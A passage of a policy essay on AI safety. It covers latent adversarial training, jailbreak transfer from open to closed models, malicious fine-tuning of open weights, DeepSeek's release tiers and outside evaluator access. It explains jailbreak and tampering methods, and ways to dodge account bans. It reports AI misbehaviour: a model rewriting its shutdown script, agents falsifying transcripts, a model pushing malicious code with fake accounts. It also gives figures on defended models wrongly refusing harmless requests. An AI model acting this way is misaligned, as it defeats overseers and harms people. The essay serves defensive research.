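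| Measure | Ordinary model | LAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG succeeds | 39% | 9% | 8% |
| Many random variations of a request succeed | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Inpainting succeeds | 98% | 94% | 32% |
| At least one of five attacks succeeds | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Model answers harmless requests that look harmful | 66% | 44% | 46% |

LAT protected the model against strange strings and random variations, but not against fluent prompts unlike those in its training data. Hu and colleagues explain that earlier methods train models to resist small changes around a fixed set of requests, and many real jailbreaks lie outside that set. DAT adds inpainted prompts to the training data and also perturbs the numbers that represent their words. This gave it an advantage in a test that included inpainting, but it also resisted the other attacks well.

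LAT reduces usefulness more than the early results suggested. The harmless requests in the first study were fairly easy to tell from harmful ones. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that on harmless requests that more closely resemble harmful ones, LAT raised Llama 3's rate of mistaken refusals from 10% to 38%. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) adds that LAT needs a lot of further training on harmless data to make up for the lost usefulness.

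Some of these mistaken refusals seem avoidable. Chen and colleagues look for many perturbations that push the later layers in different directions, rather than aiming each one at a single fixed answer. This trains the model to resist requests that use role-play, code or other languages, as well as plain requests. Their version of Llama 3 mistakenly refused 20% of harmless requests, about half as many as with LAT but still about twice as many as the original model. It was also much harder to fool with requests disguised as code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations, like earlier ones, cover only activations close to the model's normal ones.

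Adding LAT doesn't always improve other defences either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding it made RMU more robust on the Zephyr model. But in Che and colleagues' Llama 3 experiments, RMU with LAT scored worse than RMU alone after both prompt attacks and tampering. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT is hard to configure.

### When no prompt matches the tampering

Mishra and colleagues argue against treating a successful tampering attack as evidence that a prompt would work. They prove that, under realistic assumptions, steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can reproduce. A model's length limit allows only finitely many prompts, and each produces one set of activations. These sets are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a steering vector to one has essentially no chance of producing exactly another one.

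They also searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations in three models with about a billion weights or fewer. The search mostly returned the original request, which the model refused as usual. When they put 32 to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request, the model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The prompt and the steering had therefore produced similar behaviour through different activations.

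This is a good argument against equating the two kinds of attack, but most of the worst-case argument still holds. The proof concerns whether prompts can reproduce what tampering does, while *L* ≤ *T* requires tampering to reproduce what prompts can do. An exact match is also a very strict standard, since the model may well produce the same words if steering sets an activation to 0.5003 and the closest prompt gives 0.5001. Mishra and colleagues say they have not yet studied how close prompts can come.

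Their experiment with long prompts may be a bigger problem for LAT than the proof is. If successful jailbreaks move the activations far in unexpected directions, training against small changes will not cover them.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of attack succeed on the same models. Their prompt attack, which makes the answer begin with the word "Here", succeeded 93% of the time on an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and never on a version trained with LAT. Steering broke the LAT version 91% of the time. The researchers conclude that a model vulnerable to tampering isn't necessarily vulnerable to prompts. But Hu and colleagues used prompts alone to get past a LAT-trained Llama 3 on 94% of harmful tasks. The two studies used different requests and scored answers differently, so the similar percentages are partly a coincidence. Still, a developer who took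 the failure of the "Here" attack as evidence that LAT stops prompt attacks would have been badly wrong, and the steering result would have been a better guide.

### Filters, bans and practice on open models

Customers of a closed model also face filters and the risk of losing their accounts, so a weakness in the model isn't always a weakness in the service. If a jailbreak gets past the model 20% of the time and past a filter 5% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets past both 1% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because disguising a request as code might work against both. Many developers will gain more from improving the filter than from making the model resist tampering, especially if the extra robustness makes the model refuse more honest customers.

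Bans also make it hard to develop a jailbreak by trial and error, since someone who sends thousands of failed harmful requests is likely to attract attention. Attackers can avoid this by developing the jailbreak on an open-weight model, where nobody is watching, and sending only the finished prompt to the closed model. This succeeds only if the prompt *transfers*, meaning that it works on a model other than the one they developed it on.

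Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why prompts can transfer while changes to activations mostly don't. Imagine two models that give identical outputs for every input but arrange their activations differently, as if one set were a rotated copy of the other. A prompt that works on the first must work on the second. But a change *d* that pushes the first model towards harm points in an effectively random direction in the second. If the activations at that point consist of *n* numbers, the average size of the effect in the second model, as a share of the effect in the first, is about

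√(2 / (π*n*)).

With *n* = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to make the answer safer as more harmful. The researchers confirmed the pattern with real language models. They optimised a string of artificial inputs, made of numbers that correspond to no words, to jailbreak one model, and the string rarely worked on others.

Real models also differ in their outputs, so prompts transfer unevenly. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a string optimised on Vicuna, a small open model, worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but seldom on GPT-4 Turbo or two Gemini models, all of them now old. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights succeeded 24% of the time on one Llama model and 57% on a larger Qwen model. Success was lowest on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Gemini models in between. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), whose attacks simulate an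 earlier conversation, reports high rates of transfer from one open model to leading closed ones. Attacks developed on weaker open models often failed on the largest one, so attackers do better to develop their attacks on a strong model.

The kind of prompt probably explains much of this variation. Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit one model's quirks from fluent prompts that would lead almost any model trained on similar text towards a harmful answer. In their tests on five other models, inpainted prompts transferred much better than GCG strings. *Snare* (2026) found that almost no GCG strings transferred even between a model and a LoRA-tuned version of it.

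A company that builds a closed service by fine-tuning an open-weight model shouldn't rely on fine-tuning to make attack prompts fail. Anyone can download the original model, so attackers can test prompts on a model similar to the company's product. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an attack that uses the original model's activations to pick prompts likely to still work after fine-tuning.

Defenders may be able to use transfer too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether a service could first run each prompt through a small model. If a jailbreak also works on the small model, the service could detect the harmful answer before the main model replies.

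Transfer makes bans less effective, because an attacker who has practised on another model may need only a few attempts. It weakens filters less, because the developer of a closed model can keep them private, so the attacker has to test each prompt on the developer's own service.

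## How should tampering tests affect a decision to release weights?

Filters and account bans can make up for weaknesses in a closed model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up both and has to expect that someone will remove the model's refusals. The decision to publish should therefore depend much more on what the model can do after tampering than on how often the unmodified version refuses harmful requests.

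Tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, show how much a model's results can change after tampering. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than their estimate for human experts, which was about 20%. A developer that considered only the first score would have greatly underestimated what the model could be made to do once its weights were released.

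### Why irreversibility raises the standard of proof

A developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall published weights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model would bring 5 units of benefit a month for two years if it is safe, or do 10 units of net harm a month if it is dangerous. The developer puts the chance of danger at *p*.

If the developer offers the model only as a service and can withdraw it within a month, a mistake costs 10 units and a good decision brings 120. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if

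10*p* < 120(1 − *p*),

which is true for any *p* below about 92%. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues for the full two years and a mistake costs 240 units. The condition becomes 240*p* < 120(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be below one third. If the possible harm is 12,000 units, as it might be with a biological weapon, *p* has to be below 1%. The developer never needs certainty, but it needs much stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening a service.

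Real harm would change over time. It might fall once better open models replace this one, or rise as attackers find cheaper ways to tamper with it and build better tools around it.

A decision to withhold weights is easier to reverse than a decision to release them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve, and the developer can publish it then. The drawback of waiting is that a model that is competitive now may be out of date in six months.

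### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harm

OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker might, mostly using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

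They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to raise its capability in two subjects:

- **Biology.** The model learned to search the web while reasoning, and trained on a mixture of public and internal biology questions. Early tests showed that it lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into published procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
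- **Hacking.** The model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to break into a practice system or program to find a hidden string. It had a command line, standard hacking tools and a web browser, with the sites that published solutions blocked.

OpenAI compared the results with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

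On OpenAI's four biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It also fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests at least one other open model came close to the score the untuned gpt-oss got without browsing.

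Training for hacking made little difference. The tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the improvement could be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network break-ins without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would attract attention.

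OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the tuned model did not reach the High level in either subject. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights. METR (2025), an outside evaluation organisation, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. Their estimate of what gpt-oss could do may be too low, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The hacking results are also a poor guide to newer models. If general unreliability held gpt-oss back in 2025, a model that can work reliably for hours may gain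 much more from the same training.

### Why OpenAI's data filter had no clear effect

OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss knew about dangerous biology by filtering hazardous material out of its training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing. If the cuts had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology, but it did about as well as o4-mini.

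This result may be only weak evidence against filtering, the best-performing safeguard against tampering. OpenAI halved some of the datasets, whereas O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood long attacks, removed nearly all the relevant text. A model trained on 500 documents about a technique instead of 1,000 may learn it just as well. The two OpenAI models also differed in other respects, which could have hidden a small effect.

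Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that if having twice as much biology data did not help o4-mini, an attacker may not gain much by quickly training gpt-oss on more biology. That is plausible for the kinds of text that OpenAI only thinned out, but less convincing for documents that the filter removed altogether, since an attacker who restored those would be adding something new.

When deciding whether to release weights, a developer should not count filtering as a safeguard until it has tested the filtered model. A filter that sounds thorough when described can still leave the capability intact.

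### What Thinking Machines tested on Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the fine-tuning service Tinker, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. People could download the full weights from Hugging Face or fine-tune the model on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company later published a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

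Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

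The company says its fine-tuning study was an attempt to bring out worst-case capabilities. It describes training the models to comply, but not training them to get better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI also did. The result is good evidence about an attacker who removes Inkling's refusals, but weaker evidence about a well-funded group with its own data. The company also published its conclusions without the scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the altered models came to their rivals.

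For Inkling, the gap in the testing may not matter much. Thinking Machines says neither model is among the most capable, and that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects. A group able to train Inkling for biology could presumably train one of those models instead. The same test would be a much weaker basis for releasing a model more capable than any other.

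### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a summary of how it will manage its models' risks. It intends to keep publishing weights, but no longer automatically. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model that the company has cleared for its online service will need separate approval before it releases the weights.

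DeepSeek will test each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It assigns a separate tier in each area, so a model with a modest overall ranking can still be in the top tier for cyberattacks (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). The table combines these tiers with the conditions that 程 (2026) describes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

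| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against fixed "red lines"; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; ethics committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; ethics committee approval |

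The red lines come from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They matter because the tiers are relative to closed models. If closed models improve, a model whose hacking ability hasn't changed can drop from L3 to L2 without becoming any safer.

DeepSeek also plans to test models without the filters used in its online service. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that this applies to every model DeepSeek intends to publish, while 程 lists such testing among the conditions for L2.

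Concordia's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 shows how much filters can change a result. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, and Concordia published its report on 25 November. In one test, according to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A company that downloaded the model and ran it without filters would be using the version that made the attempt 40% of the time, even if it never changed the weights.

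Testing an open model requires switching off its filters, but this is a weaker test than malicious fine-tuning. In the earlier notation, Concordia's two figures both describe the original weights *W*, but an attacker can produce *W* + *D*, with the refusals gone and perhaps some capability added. A model can do very little harm in an unfiltered test only because it refuses, as gpt-oss did on the biology questions.

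The press accounts by 程, 刘 and 赵 describe unfiltered tests but do not mention malicious fine-tuning. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) does not mention it either. If DeepSeek does not fine-tune its models as an attacker would, it could place a dangerous model in too low a tier. 观察者网 also reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, though users had saved copies.

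### One model, four test results

Suppose a developer has a test of dangerous biology scored from 0 to 100, and experts have agreed that a model that scores 60 or more is too dangerous to publish. The developer tests its new model and the best existing open model in four ways.

| Test | New model | Best open model | What the developer would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on | 12 | 15 | Release it |
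| Filters off | 35 | 40 | Release it |
| Refusals removed | 50 | 48 | Adds a little risk, but stays below the threshold |
| Refusals removed, then trained for biology | 63 | 55 | Do not release it |

All the numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The new model refuses more often than its rival, so it looks safer until somebody removes the refusals. It also knows more or learns faster, which becomes clear only after further training. Under DeepSeek's tiers, the unfiltered test would put this model in L1, which requires no red-line analysis, but the last test would put it in L2 or higher.

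The developer also has to test both models in the same way. If it compared its own fully trained model (63) with the untouched rival (40), it would conclude that the release adds 23 points of capability, when the real difference is 8. Comparing its own untouched model (35) with the fully trained rival (55) would be more dangerous, because the new model would look 20 points weaker than what attackers already have.

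Test results are also uncertain. Suppose a better-designed attack could plausibly add five points. A final score of 57 would then be too close to the threshold, since nobody can withdraw the model after release if the true figure turns out to be 61. A developer could reasonably ask for a score of 54 or less.

A small developer can't spend a million dollars on full capability training to imitate an attacker, but every developer of a large open model can afford to remove its refusals. If the resulting model scores far below the threshold, even after a generous allowance for further training, the developer may be able to skip the more expensive test. In this example it could not, because the model was only 10 points below the threshold and further training added 13. The attacks should also include refusal ablation, since some safeguards that withstand fine-tuning fail against it.

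### Does an extra open model add risk?

Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little marginal risk. They reason that an attacker who can already download an equally dangerous model gains nothing from a new one, so withholding the new model would deprive honest users without protecting anyone. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because OpenAI could do so little once the weights were public. Thinking Machines also relied on the comparison for Inkling.

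The argument is sound for a single release, but it can go wrong over a series of them. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on the test above, and every developer considers an increase of three points too small to matter. Six such releases bring the best score to 68, past the danger threshold of 60, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more capable than what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

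Released models can also help developers train later ones. According to Axios, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. If we count only what each new model adds to the one before it, we therefore leave out part of what the earlier release contributed.

A fixed threshold prevents the gradual climb. In the series above, the fourth model would score 62, and its developer could not release it, however small the increase over the third. DeepSeek's approach partly works this way, because it requires a red-line analysis for any model that matches or beats the best open one. 程 reports that DeepSeek will also record how much each release adds to each risk, both marginally and cumulatively. How much this helps depends on where DeepSeek draws the lines and whether it keeps to them.

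The threshold is harder to justify once another developer's open model has crossed it. If the best open model already scores 65 after training, refusing to publish one that scores 63 does little to stop an attacker. The developer should still ask whether its model would reach more people. A model that scores slightly lower but runs on a laptop could add more risk than a stronger one that needs a room full of chips. Thinking Machines considered such differences, including whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. For that reason, it calls a finding that a model does not extend dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

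### How much time does withholding weights buy?

If a developer withholds the weights of a model that would be the most dangerous open one, the benefit lasts until someone else releases the weights of an equally dangerous model. How long that takes depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* put that lag at less than a year.

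The gpt-oss results suggest that the lag between closed and open models can be shorter. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, and OpenAI had released o3 only about four months earlier. But o3 was no longer the most dangerous closed model when gpt-oss came out, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. The comparison also involves only one company, which chose to publish a model close to its own recent best, so it is weak evidence about open models in general.

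A short gap between closed and open models is particularly worrying when it comes to hacking. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. If open models trail by less than a year in hacking too, people will be able to download a model with similar abilities by about April 2027. Guancha (观察者网) reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of open release. Fine-tuning those models on hacking tasks would show whether the ability can be restored.

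A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use it. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time if they have early access to a capable model, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. A few months is much less useful against a biological threat, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for biology than for hacking, and to hold a model back longer if it crosses that threshold.

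The possibility that a rival will soon release a similar model weakens the case for withholding weights but doesn't remove it. The rival may also decide to wait, and is more likely to if the leading developers have waited.

### Weighing the benefits

Releasing weights has substantial benefits. Open models allowed researchers to discover that a single direction inside a model can control refusals. As 程 describes its policy, DeepSeek also says that customers who run a model locally can keep control of their data, and that open models reduce dependence on any single provider. A hospital that can't legally send patient records to an outside company may have no other way to use a capable model.

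Thinking Machines is most concerned with competition. It argues that without strong open models, the skills needed to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. The company makes its money helping customers adapt models, so it gains from this view. The argument may still be right, but a developer that profits from a release is not an impartial judge of its risks. 刘 raises the same doubt about DeepSeek and wonders whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with business.

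Open models can also help defenders. The team that won the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for AI security tools, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into a set of models that check text against a safety policy. But attackers can use the same hacking skills, and they need to find only one unpatched system. Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on how quickly organisations install fixes, which a test of the model can't measure.

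If developers count only the risk a release adds beyond that of existing open models, they should count these benefits the same way. A new model that is no more dangerous than existing open ones because it is no more capable may not add much for researchers or hospitals either. It can still be worth releasing if it is cheaper, easier to run, better in a neglected language, or available on better terms.

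Some benefits don't require publishing the weights. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from a monitored service for a limited group, to general access and hosted fine-tuning, and finally to open weights if the evidence supports it. It believes that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the host monitor customers and cut them off. That seems right for a company that wants a model to write in its house style, but it isn't right for the hospital, whose records would still go to the host, or for customers who want to be sure that nobody can alter or withdraw their model.

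The early stages can show how ordinary users misuse a model and what defenders can do with it, but they show less about the most serious attackers, who have a strong incentive to behave well on a monitored service and wait for the weights. A trial period with little observed misuse therefore can't replace testing the model with malicious fine-tuning.

The balance between the benefits and risks of release depends on the subject. A developer whose model shows dangerous biological capability after malicious fine-tuning should withhold the weights, because few users need that capability and the possible harm is enormous. The developer might be able to remove the knowledge, repeat the test, and release a version that serves nearly everyone else. Hacking is a harder case because it is difficult to separate from ordinary programming. Giving defenders a head start before releasing the weights may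 be better than releasing them immediately or never, provided that the developer also tests how much hacking capability an attacker could add by tampering.

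## Which outsiders should be allowed to examine or modify internals?

A developer can keep a model's weights and still let selected outsiders examine or alter its internals, which gives them more access than a prompt-only service but less than downloadable weights. Hardly anyone outside the company needs a full copy of a closed model. Outsiders who can study the internals may find dangers that the developer missed, but they could also misuse the access or leak what they learn. The best compromise is probably to give deep access to a few independent evaluators, and to let many more people who defend computer systems use capable models without access to the internals.

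### From outputs to a full copy

The smallest extension of an ordinary service is to return the model's probabilities along with its text, so that evaluators can study rare behaviour. Suppose a dangerous answer consists of three word fragments with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0001, so the model would give this answer about once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who saw only text would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

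Testing a version of a model without safeguards shows whether the model can't do something or merely refuses to. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, outside evaluators may test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

Fine-tuning lets evaluators measure how much capability an attacker could add, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This requires training on harmful data, which commercial fine-tuning services try to block, so the developer has to turn off that screening for evaluators. The altered model can stay on the developer's machines.

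Activations can reveal information that the model doesn't put into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They trained the pair to make the reconstruction close to the original, which rewards descriptions that carry information about the activations. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. Plausible descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

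Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can also examine training data, code, internal test results and earlier versions of the model, and they can question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late for some risks. Its example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI agents at a much earlier stage of development.

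A full copy mainly adds independence, since the developer can no longer watch the tests, change the model between them or end the access.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) group the options for external access into three levels. They wanted to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

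| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as probabilities, and fine-tuning | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full use of activations, and custom training methods | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

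These levels are a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Charnock and colleagues class access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests as black-box, the shallowest level, although that version's answers could be more dangerous than anything an evaluator learns from output probabilities.

### The case for white-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that prompting a model can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Their example is a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to prompts can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. With access to the activations, the auditor can also train a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. If no classifier can do so, the model probably isn't picking up the difference, so it can't act on it.

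Access to internals also helps auditors trace a problem to its cause and makes an audit harder to game. A developer that knows the test prompts can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that even a model whose users can only send prompts should get a white-box audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for simpler audits and treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it carries fewer risks and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Auditors should keep testing with prompts, but this doesn't make tests that tamper with internals redundant, since tampering can produce failures that no prompt could.

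Developers worry about security, trade secrets and cost. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

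The worry about trade secrets seems the weakest of these. Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers, so employees may leak more know-how than auditors do. The worry about theft is stronger, because each outsider who can copy the weights adds to the number of people with that access, which some of RAND's experts already wanted to cut to the low tens.

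### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Most outside evaluators have worked with prompts and had very little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as "highly limited" and at developers' discretion. Developers can also withdraw access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time AISI was absent from the tests before an Anthropic release.

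METR's access to Anthropic's models varied in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It relied mainly on this information rather than its own tests.

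Outsiders with access to internal documents have found problems that they could not have found by prompting a model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

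In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

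METR reviewed that report as part of an 11-week assessment at Anthropic, which included about 15 staff interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted material.

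These discoveries came from documents, internal figures and interviews, so they support wider access to information more than access to weights. Anthropic's staff made the discovery about Opus 4.6's activations, and outsiders usually depend on what a developer chooses to report about a model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a recent example. Anthropic's readings of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but the model's system card has little information on how that awareness changed its behaviour. An evaluator who could suppress the awareness by steering, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.5, could measure the effect.

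The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar gap. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents had written out their reasoning. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Activations would have been harder for the agents to falsify, but the investigators might not have learned much from them, because current tools for reading activations work poorly on large models doing long tasks.

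Developers have since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Anthropic granted such access to METR researchers in October (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

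OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The review could show whether the tests detect deception, but it involves much narrower access than an employee has.

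### When evaluators cause the danger

Evaluators can do harm without meaning to. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a hacking test in July 2026. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI identified no resulting harm.

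AISI then repeated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. More prompts may not resolve that disagreement, because the models might recognise those as tests too, but reading or steering their activations might.

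AISI restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Vetting the evaluator's staff would not have prevented this incident, because the staff were honest and the model exceeded its task. A developer that lends out a version of its model with weaker safeguards should therefore vet the staff and also inspect the environment where the model will run.

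### Secure access to internals

Outsiders can run white-box tests through a remote interface without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box access* and say it allows techniques such as fine-tuning, attacks on activations, and detailed study of a model's inner workings. In their comparison, unrestricted white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights.

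The interface has to limit what it returns, because activations can give the weights away. Suppose a layer computes *Az*, where *A* is a square block of weights and *z* is a list of 4,096 numbers. If the interface returns both *z* and *Az*, an evaluator can collect them for 4,096 suitable inputs, set the lists side by side as *Z* and *Y* = *AZ*, and calculate

*A* = *YZ*⁻¹.

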